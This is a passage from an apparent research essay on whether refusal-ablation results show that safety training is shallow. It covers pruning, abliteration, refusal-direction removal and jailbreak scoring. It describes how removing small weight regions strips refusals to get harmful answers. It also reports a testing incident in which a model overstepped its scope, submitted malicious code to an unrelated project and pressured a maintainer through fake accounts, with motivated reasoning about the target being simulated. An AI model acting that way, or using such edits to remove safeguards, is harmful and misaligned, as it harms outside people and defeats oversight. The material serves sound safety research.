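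### Two models with the same refusal gate

A toy example makes it easier to see what a refusal score can't tell us. Suppose that two chat models refuse by means of the same ten weights. Each weight $w_i$ equals 0.2 and multiplies a feature $f_i$, which is 1 if the request shows a particular sign of harm and 0 otherwise. The model refuses when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i f_i > 1$$

A plainly harmful request has all ten features, so the sum is 2 and the model refuses. A harmless request has at most two, so the sum is at most 0.4 and the model answers.

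In one model, the wrapped model, post-training changed only these ten weights. In the other, the reshaped model, post-training also changed millions of other weights. As a result, the reshaped model admits mistakes in its own code, tells users when their business plans have a serious flaw, and won't exploit the other side's arithmetic error when negotiating for someone. The wrapped model behaves in these situations as the base model would.

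Setting the ten weights to zero makes the sum 0 for every request, so on 100 plainly harmful prompts, each model goes from 100 refusals to none. If the two models are equally good at science questions, their utility scores match too. An experimenter who has just these scores can't tell the models apart, even though only the wrapped model's alignment is a thin layer.

Reading the responses might help, because a scorer that looks only for stock refusal phrases would count an answer as a successful attack even if the reshaped model had filled it with warnings or left out the dangerous part. Something like this happens in real models. Liu and colleagues changed the response template on most harmful prompts, but this produced almost no harmful compliance. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that linear interventions control behaviour uniformly across kinds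 of refusal, even though the mechanisms behind them differ.

A fair objection to the toy example is that it stipulates that the reshaped model's better dispositions never lead it to refuse. If training had given a model a general aversion to harming people, we might expect it to decline some harmful requests even without the gate, much as an employee who forgets the company's fraud policy may still not want to help a fraudster. In the Llama 2 experiments, refusals nearly disappeared. This is evidence against those models having a strong aversion to harm that worked independently of the refusal mechanism. It is only weak evidence against subtler changes, or against changes in dispositions unrelated to harmful requests.

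### How far a sparse region should shift opinion

We can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence in terms of how strongly each hypothesis predicted that evidence. Suppose that exactly one of two views is true. The wrapper view, W, holds that post-training added a refusal layer and left the model's dispositions as they were. The narrow-behaviour view, N, stands here for the case in which refusal is just as simple but training changed other dispositions too. Give each a probability of 0.5 at the start. Suppose also that we would expect to find a sparse safety region, S, with probability 0.9 under the wrapper view and 0.8 under the narrow-behaviour view. Then

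$$P(W\mid S)=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.8\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.85}\approx0.53$$

Suppose the chance of finding a sparse region is 0.9 if the wrapper view is right and 0.8 if the other view is right. Finding one then raises the probability of the wrapper view from 50% to about 53%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The size of the change depends on the ratio between 0.9 and 0.8, so evidence that is very likely under both views can't do much to separate them.

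Someone convinced by the fraud-policy objection might think a sparse region much less likely if training had changed the model broadly. Replacing 0.8 with 0.3 raises the probability of the wrapper view to 75%, so much of the disagreement depends on this one number. The method-artifact reading moves the probability back towards 50%. If there was an even chance that the search would have returned a small region in any model, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.95 and 0.65, and the probability of the wrapper view falls to 59%.

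Ten independent findings at the original odds would raise the probability of the wrapper view to about 76%, but most localization studies use related methods on models with similar training, so their results are far from independent and together raise it by less. Supporters of the wrapper view also have other kinds of evidence. For example, *Beyond Safe Data* cites a theoretical argument that fine-tuning makes aligned models revert towards their pretraining distribution. Such evidence needs its own probability estimates, and it may favour the wrapper view more strongly than sparsity does.

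### Where the readings disagree

Experiments that compare models, behaviours or search methods are more useful here than further demonstrations that refusal can be removed. In one such comparison, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the same three base models to refuse, and found that the method affected which components mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, while an MLP layer had the largest effect after training on written safety reasoning. This fits the narrow-behaviour reading, under which the region should depend on what the model was trained to do. But the preference-trained models were trained on a different number of prompts from the others, and all three methods still taught refusal, so the experiment doesn't show what broader training would do.

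The predictions below are for each reading in a fairly pure form. Mixed versions are possible, and probably more realistic.

| Experiment | Thin layer | Narrow behaviour | Product of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusal, then test honesty, advice and moral judgement | Results close to the base model's | Results can stay close to the aligned model's | Results depend on which region the search selected |
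| Repeat the search with other harmful prompts | Largely the same region | Largely the same region, if the kind of refusal is the same | The region moves with the dataset and cutoff |
| Search for other abilities, such as mathematics | Refusal is unusually localized | Other narrow abilities are about as localized | Small regions turn up for almost any behaviour |
| Train safety through a wider range of judgements | The region stays small | The region grows or spreads | Its size follows the cutoff more than the training |

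## What the ablation scores measure

When an ablation study reports that a model has lost its safety, the evidence is usually an attack success rate, which depends on the prompts the researchers used and what they counted as a success. In their Llama 2 experiments, Wei and colleagues counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as a success. A high score therefore shows that the model has stopped using those phrases. Inferring from this that the model has started giving harmful help is often right, but sometimes badly wrong.

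### AdvBench and the phrase lists

Their prompts come from AdvBench, a collection introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its creators wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an "uncensored" chat model and had it write more in the same style. Most of the prompts are blunt one-sentence demands, and many are near-duplicates. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts.

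The AdvBench paper originally counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the task, and acknowledged that deciding this might take human judgement. Searching for refusal phrases instead takes little computation and always gives the same result, but researchers use different lists. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) uses a list that it credits to the AdvBench paper, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also the single words "illegal" and "unethical". The list in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) has only apologies, statements of inability and phrases such as "As an AI". A response that explains a crime and adds that it is illegal would count as a refusal on the first list and a success on the second. The list that *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026)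 uses to detect refusals of harmless requests even includes "creativity", "self-care" and "awesome coffee".

Refusal phrases can also influence which weights a study selects. When Wei and colleagues computed importance scores from only the opening judgement of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", the scores worked about as well as those computed from whole responses. So the search for a safety region and the test that confirms it can both depend on the same few words.

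### A reply that neither refuses nor helps

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to forge a doctor's note. The chatbot replies that schools take doctor's notes seriously, and suggests thinking about who will read the note and talking to a parent first. This reply contains no refusal phrase, so a search for such phrases counts it as a successful attack, even though the pupil still has no note. If the chatbot instead says "I'm sorry you feel unwell" and then writes a convincing forgery, the same search counts the reply as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry".

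The alternative is to have a judge, usually another language model, rate whether the answer would actually help. The judge that Souly and colleagues built, StrongREJECT, first decides whether the response is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

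The chatbot's useless advice is not a refusal, so the first factor is 1. If the judge gives it 1 out of 5 for being specific and 2 out of 5 for being convincing, these become 0 and 0.25, and the score is 0.125. The forged note would score close to 1.

To compare scoring methods, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 responses to jailbreak prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching scores were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while scores from StrongREJECT and a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, were each only about 0.01 higher. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. We can't simply subtract 0.48 from the ablation results, because many of these jailbreaks had confused the model or failed to work, and an ablated model may answer a plain question much more coherently.

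A response can fail to help with a harmful request without explicitly refusing it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes a dataset of 330 responses to jailbreak prompts, none of them explicit refusals, of which human labels mark only 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu also found that model-based judges misclassify some of these responses. More than a third of the successes reported by one widely used judge were failures according to the human labels. The most accurate of the six judges, which breaks each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, counted 3.9% of the failures as successes.

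Phrase matching is especially inaccurate on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled 50 responses from one such model by hand. A phrase search detected only 36% of the refusals, though it classified all the other responses correctly. Its overall accuracy was 68%, which implies that half the responses were refusals. The true attack success rate was therefore 50%, but the phrase search would have given a rate of 82%.

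### Fifty neurons that change the wording

The perturbation probing study by Liu and colleagues shows how far the wording of a refusal can come apart from its substance. The researchers started from the first token of the response. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. They averaged the logits of a few typical refusal openings, such as "I" and "Sorry", and subtracted the average for agreement openings, such as "Sure" and "Here":

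$$F=\bar z_{\text{refusal}}-\bar z_{\text{agreement}}$$

If the refusal tokens average 13 and the agreement tokens average 5, the gap F is 8, so we would expect a refusal. In intact models, the sign of F correctly predicted the response on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

To find the neurons behind this gap, the researchers compared the model's activations on harmful prompts with its activations on the same prompts with keywords misspelt. A neuron ranked highly if its activation changed a lot and its output strongly affected the gap. They selected the top 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, a chat model with four billion weights. These 50 are in roughly the last fifth of the network. Ablating them reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new prompts, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons'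 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six of the harmless requests they tried.

By the usual standards of localization, this is a tiny safety region. But the researchers read the ablated model's responses to all 520 AdvBench prompts and found that the format had changed on 80% of them, while only three complied with the harmful request. Those three were all about cybersecurity and carried disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning. For example, instead of writing that it could not help with hacking, it wrote that hacking is illegal and can lead to prison.

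The figure of three probably slightly undercounts the harmful responses. Another 96 responses changed from refusals to responses the researchers call unclear, and some of these began an article or story on the harmful topic before changing course. Counting all 96 as harmful would bring the total to 99, or 19%.

Whether a response that changed format counts as a success under phrase matching also depends on the phrase list. Many of the new warnings contain "illegal" or "unethical", which are on some lists but not others. The table estimates how different rules would score the responses to prompts that the model refused before the ablation. The first two rows assume that every warning contains one of those two words, and that neither the warnings nor the unclear responses contain any other listed phrase.

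| Scoring rule | Successes among 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| Short list of apologies and statements of inability | about 76% |
| Long list that includes "illegal" and "unethical" | about 18% |
| Harmful compliance as judged by Liu and colleagues | 0.6% |

The long list gets closer to the truth, but partly by luck. It would miss the three harmful responses, because their disclaimers mention illegality.

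Changes of wording alone don't quite explain the high attack success rates that earlier ablation studies reported for Llama 2. Wei and colleagues say they followed the AdvBench paper's scoring. If they used the long list credited to it, warnings like Qwen's would have counted as refusals, so their ablated models must have been writing something else. That could have been harmful instructions or vague or rambling text, which a phrase search can't distinguish.

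The 50-neuron ablation also may not have removed refusal thoroughly. It shrank the logit gap without reversing it, so perhaps the model kept warning people because much of the refusal mechanism was still working. Liu and colleagues reply that the warnings survived the ablation of 500 neurons, and that the model's tendency to argue against harmful premises with facts survived everything they tried. However, they also report that ablating the 50 neurons flipped 12 of 14 refusals "to compliance" in a smaller test on their 16 original prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520. The most likely explanation is that the smaller test, which generated only 60 tokens per response, counted anything that no longer looked like a refusal as compliance.

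The researchers describe the stock refusal as a thin template over more robust safety behavior, which they attribute mainly to pretraining. When they compared the base and chat versions of another Qwen model, all the weight changes large enough to detect were in the attention modules and none were in the 50 neurons they had identified. The base model already leaned towards refusal words, with a gap of about 4 compared with about 16 after post-training. If this is right, part of the thin-layer view is correct, since the trained refusal is easy to strip away. But what remains is not a model that readily helps with crimes. (Nor does this give post-training much credit for the caution underneath.)

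### Other harms and other model families

Even within one model, the 50 neurons did not cover every kind of harm equally. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, about two thirds of the neurons were the same, but the most important neuron from the general search did not rank in the top 500. Ablating the general neurons changed 7 of 17 suicide-related responses from "unclear" to "refuse", which the researchers count as an improvement. Judging by their examples, the change was mostly in wording, from "I am unable to" to "I cannot". Given another prompt, a request to glorify suicide, the ablated model began a piece of fiction instead of refusing.

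A refusal direction found with safety prompts also doesn't account for all refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* removed such a direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Refusals fell to almost zero on two sets of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The prompts were ones Gemma had originally refused, so for Llama and Qwen this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison.

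The neuron method transferred unevenly between model families. Ablating 50 neurons reduced the logit gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and in Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 models. Liu and colleagues think that neurons in Gemma 2's earlier layers carry a refusal signal that the attention modules cancel before it reaches the output. The null results show only that the method found no small set of neurons to remove, not that refusal is impossible to remove. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 50 neurons flipped only 5 of 12 refusals. Ablating 1,000 flipped all 12, but damaged about half the responses, including one that contained a run of words with no spaces. A phrase search would count garbled text like this as a success.

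### Refusal in reasoning models

A chat model without a chain of thought has to start refusing or answering with its first token. A reasoning model can commit to either at any point in its reasoning, so a method built around the first word of the response may miss much of what leads to a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied this in four openly available models by generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers from each chain. The answers varied much less when the chain was fixed, so the written reasoning affected whether the model refused.

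The models differed in where this happened. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned by imitating a larger model's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome, and two sentences with nearly the same meaning could reliably lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about written safety policies, the outcome developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. If so, results from imitation-trained models, which are common in safety research, may be a poor guide to other models.

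Yamaguchi and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from each model and scored the final answers with StrongREJECT. Harmful compliance rose in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the share of refusals on 487 test prompts fell from 93.4% to 3.5%. But on 24 prompts that every intact model had refused, the average StrongREJECT score ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the tokens used to find the direction. The ablated models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests. After one version of the ablation, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish its reasoning about 40% of the time. Refusal was therefore harder to separate from general ability in these models than in ordinary chat models.

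Yang and colleagues found that one of the same models partly rebuilt its refusals through its reasoning. They pushed its activations away from refusal on 100 requests that it normally refused. The model complied with 39% when they kept its original chain of thought, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new one during the intervention. When they gave these new chains of thought to the unaltered model, it complied with 48%. Part of what determined refusal was in text the model had already written, so searching the weights alone would not find it. This result comes from a single model, which was trained by imitation.

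### Ablated models that do give harmful help

Some researchers have checked the content of the responses and found it harmful, which is the best reply to these doubts about scoring. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores for 13 chat models. One came from a phrase search, and the other from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, which classified each response as safe or unsafe. Removing the refusal direction lowered both scores, so the models were producing unsafe text as well as dropping their apologies.

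They also tested six of the models on 159 harmful requests and scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier, the one that had agreed closely with human ratings. The results appear below, with and without each model's default system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation).

| Model, refusal direction removed | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
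| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the system prompt, the intact Llama 2 models complied with under 1% of these requests and the intact Qwen models with under 10%. So removing one direction did lead to harmful answers, often to most of the requests. But it did not remove everything in Llama 2 that lets a system prompt produce refusals. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt does not fully explain the difference between the families.

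The StrongREJECT scores from Yamaguchi and colleagues are similar evidence for reasoning models, since a vague or useless answer would have scored close to zero. Chen and colleagues also used a model trained to rate harmfulness in their work on safety neurons. The main Llama 2 pruning result has no such check. Many of the pruned models' responses were probably harmful too, given what happened when others removed the refusal direction from the same models, but the phrase scores don't show how many.

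In several model families, removing a small part of the network is enough to get harmful, usable answers, so the ablation findings can't be dismissed as an artifact of phrase matching. But the Qwen3-4B result is a reason for caution about individual studies, because a region can pass every causal test for controlling refusal words and still have little control over whether the model helps.

### What no refusal benchmark tests

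Better judges make the attack success rate more accurate, but they don't widen what it covers. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT all test whether a model will produce harmful content on request. The StrongREJECT prompts, for example, cover illegal goods, non-violent crime, hate, disinformation, violence and sexual content. Much of what people want from an aligned model is missing:

- Honesty, such as admitting that it doesn't know something or that its own work has failed.
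- Conduct in agentic tasks, where the model acts through software tools over many steps. It might delete a failing test when the user wanted the bug fixed.
- Power-seeking, such as acquiring passwords, money or computing resources that its task doesn't require.
- Treatment of users, including whether it flatters them or takes advantage of someone in distress.

The utility tests in these studies don't cover any of this either.

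Liu and colleagues give a small example of what a wider test can detect. When a user challenged a correct answer, Qwen3.5-2B gave in on 36.7% of 30 factual questions. Ablating 20 neurons reduced this to zero. But on 200 prompts that began with a false statement from the user, ablating 10 neurons cut the model's rate of correcting the user from 51.5% to zero. The same small circuit was behind both giving in to users and correcting them, and AdvBench has no prompts that would show a change in either behavior.

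## Whether removing refusal changes a model's judgements and values

Refusal benchmarks do not measure moral judgement, which offers a fairly direct test of whether refusal is a proxy for a model's values. If it is, removing refusal should also change how the model tells right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the weights of three chat models, then measured how often they refused harmful requests and how well they judged 48 moral scenarios in a forced-choice test.

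### Moral judgement without refusal

| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Judgement accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 → 0 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

OLMo lost all its refusals and judged the scenarios about as well as before. The figures for this model differ slightly in the paper's main text, where refusal falls from 0.25 to 0 on a milder set of requests that includes borderline ones, and judgement goes from 0.75 to 0.73. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with 48 scenarios, 0.73 is one fewer correct answer than before and the other figure, 0.79, is two more. The test's small size is more of a problem. A score of 0.75 on 48 items has a standard error of about 0.06, so a modest decline could easily go unnoticed. Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, since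 it would stay the same if the edit made five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right.

Llama, by contrast, went from 36 correct answers to 29. If each scenario had two possible answers, it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The decline was specific to the refusal direction. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747, with a spread of 0.007, and removing a direction associated with the assistant's tone of voice left it at 0.75. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests, as it had before the edit, but its accuracy on moral judgements fell by 0.083 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.17).

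These results rule out one simple picture, in which refusal is a separate gate in every model and can always be lifted off cleanly. They fit that picture well for OLMo, reasonably well for Qwen and badly for Llama. In a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson could not make the comparison at all, because the only direction whose removal stopped most refusals also made the output incoherent. (Yamaguchi and colleagues did suppress most refusals in the same model with a single direction, so the choice of direction may be partly to blame.)

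The OLMo result counts against the idea that refusal *is* the model's moral judgement, but it doesn't show how much post-training added to that judgement, or that the values it instilled survived the loss of refusal. Showing either would require knowing how well the base model judges the same scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson argues that OLMo acquired most of its moral understanding in pretraining. If so, someone who thinks alignment is a thin layer would also expect judgement to stay at 0.75, because the layer never supplied it.

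### A single direction is not a few weights

All of these edits are low-rank, not sparse, so they can change every weight in a matrix. Many parts of the network also help produce the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads in OLMo write along it just before the model starts its answer. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution and the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers supplied 38% of everything written along that direction.

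So we can't assume that pruning a small set of weights would affect moral judgement in the same way. Wei and colleagues did not test moral judgement in their pruned Llama 2 models.

The method of removal matters even when the direction is the same. In a separate experiment on OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights unchanged and removed the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer. The refusal rate rose from 0.62 to 0.78. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model began refusing 33 that it had previously answered and answering 17 that it had previously refused, and its responses remained coherent. Removing random directions changed none of these decisions. The refusal direction was clearly involved in refusal, but removing it at one layer did not stop the model from refusing.

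### How much moral information refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation for the difference between OLMo and Llama is that their refusals depend on different amounts of moral information. The evidence comes from a patching experiment, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and looks at what changes. It went roughly as follows:

1. Write pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. One illustrative pair asks for help embezzling from an employer and for help keeping honest records of the employer's funds.
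2. Run the model on both requests, and copy the activations that feed its decision from one run into the other. Measure how far this moves the model along the refusal direction, and how far along a second direction that separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts.
3. Do the same again, but copy only the part of the difference that lies along the top *k* moral directions. These are the directions that best capture the contrast between moral and neutral text.
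4. Divide the movement in step 3 by the movement in step 2.

For a readout *r*, which is either refusal or judgement, this gives

$$R_r(k)=\frac{\text{movement in } r \text{ when only } k \text{ moral directions are copied}}{\text{movement in } r \text{ when everything is copied}}$$

For example, suppose copying everything moves the model by 0.08 along the refusal direction, and copying three moral directions moves it by 0.02. Then R is 0.25, and three quarters of the movement comes from outside those three directions. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement with 1, 3, 8 and 16 moral directions, a procedure called a rank sweep.

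| Moral directions copied | Judgement transfer | Refusal transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the researcher copied more moral directions, the model's judgement kept changing, but refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single direction for harmfulness moved refusal by 0.33 of the full amount, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. Random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes from these results that OLMo's refusals respond mainly to harmfulness, but the results are not evidence about whether the model's values changed.

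The evidence for the levelling-off is decent, but the evidence for a gap between refusal and judgement is weaker than it looks in the table. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests: 23 from the original experiment and 19 from a replication, in which 48 new pairs were screened and 19 passed. With 16 directions, the 95% interval for refusal transfer is 0.13 to 0.41, well below the judgement estimate of 0.66. But the judgement figures come from the same pairs in every version of the analysis, so the replication tested only the refusal half of the comparison. On a related measure, Reblitz-Richardson estimated the gap itself at 0.21, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The researcher calculated that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether there is a gap.

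The gap also depends on the layer. To compare OLMo with Llama, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment at an earlier layer in both models. At that layer, refusal transfer in OLMo was 0.43 and judgement transfer was 0.53, a much smaller difference. In Llama, refusal transfer was 0.85 and judgement transfer was 0.79, while the harmfulness direction alone gave only 0.59. Llama's refusals seem to use about as much moral information as its judgements do. That would explain why removing its refusal direction damaged its judgement, since the direction would have carried moral content that both relied on.

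This explanation is hard to confirm with only a few models. Llama and OLMo also differ in their training data and methods, and either difference might explain why the edit was clean in one but not the other.

### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Moral scenarios are still fairly close in subject to the requests that models refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) studied a much less related subject, predictions about the Warsaw stock exchange. "Abliteration" is the popular name for editing the refusal direction out of a model's weights. People who distribute "uncensored" models often say it removes refusals and nothing else.

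Fafuła compared two chat models, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with abliterated versions published by a single third party. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five repetitions. None of the models refused, so any differences in the results can't be due to the abliterated versions answering questions that the originals declined.

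| Change after removing refusal | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the sentence against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of that sentence | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result because Fafuła registered the prediction in advance. The 95% intervals for the increase are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, and it appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks for each model. A rising market can't explain it, since the original and edited models read identical briefs and the edited ones were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. The edited models were not better at picking shares. Edited Gemma's predictions made money in rising weeks and lost it in falling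 ones, which is the expected result of betting more often on a rise.

Some of the other results are less firm. Fafuła predicted that the edited models would give fewer answers with very low confidence, but almost none of the models gave such answers in the first place. Fafuła treats the result on uncertainty words as exploratory because the list of words dates from after the experiment.

Fafuła's quality checks show how experiments on edited models from the internet can go wrong. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this by checking the exact number of tokens in each prompt, then discarded the whole run and collected the data again. An earlier pilot seemed to show that abliteration removed doubt in general, but it had compared models compressed with different software. With properly matched models, Gemma's stated confidence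 fell slightly after abliteration.

### A change of values or collateral damage

Fafuła thinks the edit damaged a decision process unrelated to refusal, and gives two reasons for rejecting the alternative that the edited models were just speaking more freely. The first is that the models weren't refusing this task, so refusal couldn't have been holding them back. The second is that removing an inhibition should have made the models more confident, but only Qwen became more confident.

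The confidence argument is weaker than it looks. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01, although the share of its predictions with confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16% to 30%. The other model became clearly more confident. These results don't rule out that the refusal direction carries some general caution as well as refusal. A model with less caution might well predict more rises and write about uncertainty less often.

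A more serious gap is that Fafuła did not test models with random edits, so we can't tell whether the extra optimism came from removing refusal in particular or would follow any comparable change to the weights. Random directions like Reblitz-Richardson's would help as a control. The third party's procedure is also not fully public, so the edited models may differ from the originals in more than the refusal direction. Fafuła did check for general damage. Qwen followed the formatting instructions equally well before and after the edit, though Gemma became somewhat less specific about what would change its answer.

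Optimism about share prices is not obviously a value, whatever its cause. A change of values should show up in more than one kind of task. The edited models might also be more likely to encourage a user to quit a steady job, or to approve a bridge design with a thin safety margin, but the effect might appear only when they play a research director in Polish. Fafuła acknowledges that the shift could reflect a more general tendency to agree, and that checking this would require tests outside finance.

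Premise 3 of the thin-layer argument holds that the parts removed matter to refusal and little else. An edit that changes thousands of decisions unrelated to refusal suggests otherwise, but these side effects are not evidence that alignment instilled deep values either. Fafuła compared the edited chat models with the original chat models, and did not include the base models from which both descend. If the edited models had moved back towards their base models, that would support the thin-layer view, while a move in some other direction would make unintended damage from the edit a more likely explanation.

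### Judging correctly and acting accordingly

Neither experiment measured whether a model acts on its moral judgements. A model can judge a case of fraud correctly and still help someone commit fraud. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, the model had to give a verdict, and Fafuła's models made decisions with no obvious moral stakes.

Reblitz-Richardson's other results suggest that this gap is large, at least in OLMo. The weight edit that left its moral judgement almost unchanged also raised its compliance with borderline requests from 0.75 to 1.00. Even before the edit, OLMo was almost as likely to comply with a request when it had understood the moral content (0.77) as when it had not (0.73).

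A security incident in July 2026 shows a similar gap in a much more capable model whose refusals nobody had removed. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network, and the model also had access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off for the test.

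Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. They stopped just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its work so far. In different versions, they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

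With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, or preparing to, in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

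Mythos 5 often reasoned during the task that the maintainer was simulated, so one could object that it was acting on its judgement after all, and that the judgement was wrong. But its arguments were poor. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an invented character, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would let the model continue, and they call this a form of motivated reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any reasoning about harm.

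A model may not have a single judgement that a questionnaire can measure. Mythos 5 gave one judgement when asked and reached a different one, or none, during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks with many steps, but they lacked the training information to check this. Their evidence also comes entirely from cybersecurity exercises.

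Good conduct can be just as hard to interpret, because models can behave the same way for different reasons. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, tried in 1% of runs. In the rest, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

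There is some evidence that a judgement can affect what a model does if it is part of the model's reasoning at the time. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning before it answered. After reading that a harmless request would contribute to harm, the model refused in all seven cases tested. Arguments that a harmful request was acceptable led it to comply in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when the researcher repeated the test. These samples are tiny, and the researcher, not the model, supplied the arguments. Still, the results suggest that what a model concludes while deciding matters more than what it would say if asked separately.

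The Mythos 5 results limit what we can infer from the OLMo experiment. A model that still gets three quarters of the moral scenarios right after losing refusal may or may not behave well as an agent. The results are not evidence about where safety sits in the weights, because nobody removed anything from Mythos 5.

### Looking for values directly

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that carry its values, rather than remove refusal and check what else changes. Reblitz-Richardson tried this by searching for a judgement direction in OLMo, and found one that separates approving from disapproving verdicts. The model did not need this direction to make moral verdicts. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from the activations at one layer, accuracy on 120 moral questions was 0.758, compared with 0.742 before. However, the model refused 12 more of the 100 harmful requests, and did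 not start answering any that it had refused. Information about moral judgement may feed into refusal, or the direction may just happen to lie close to the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open.

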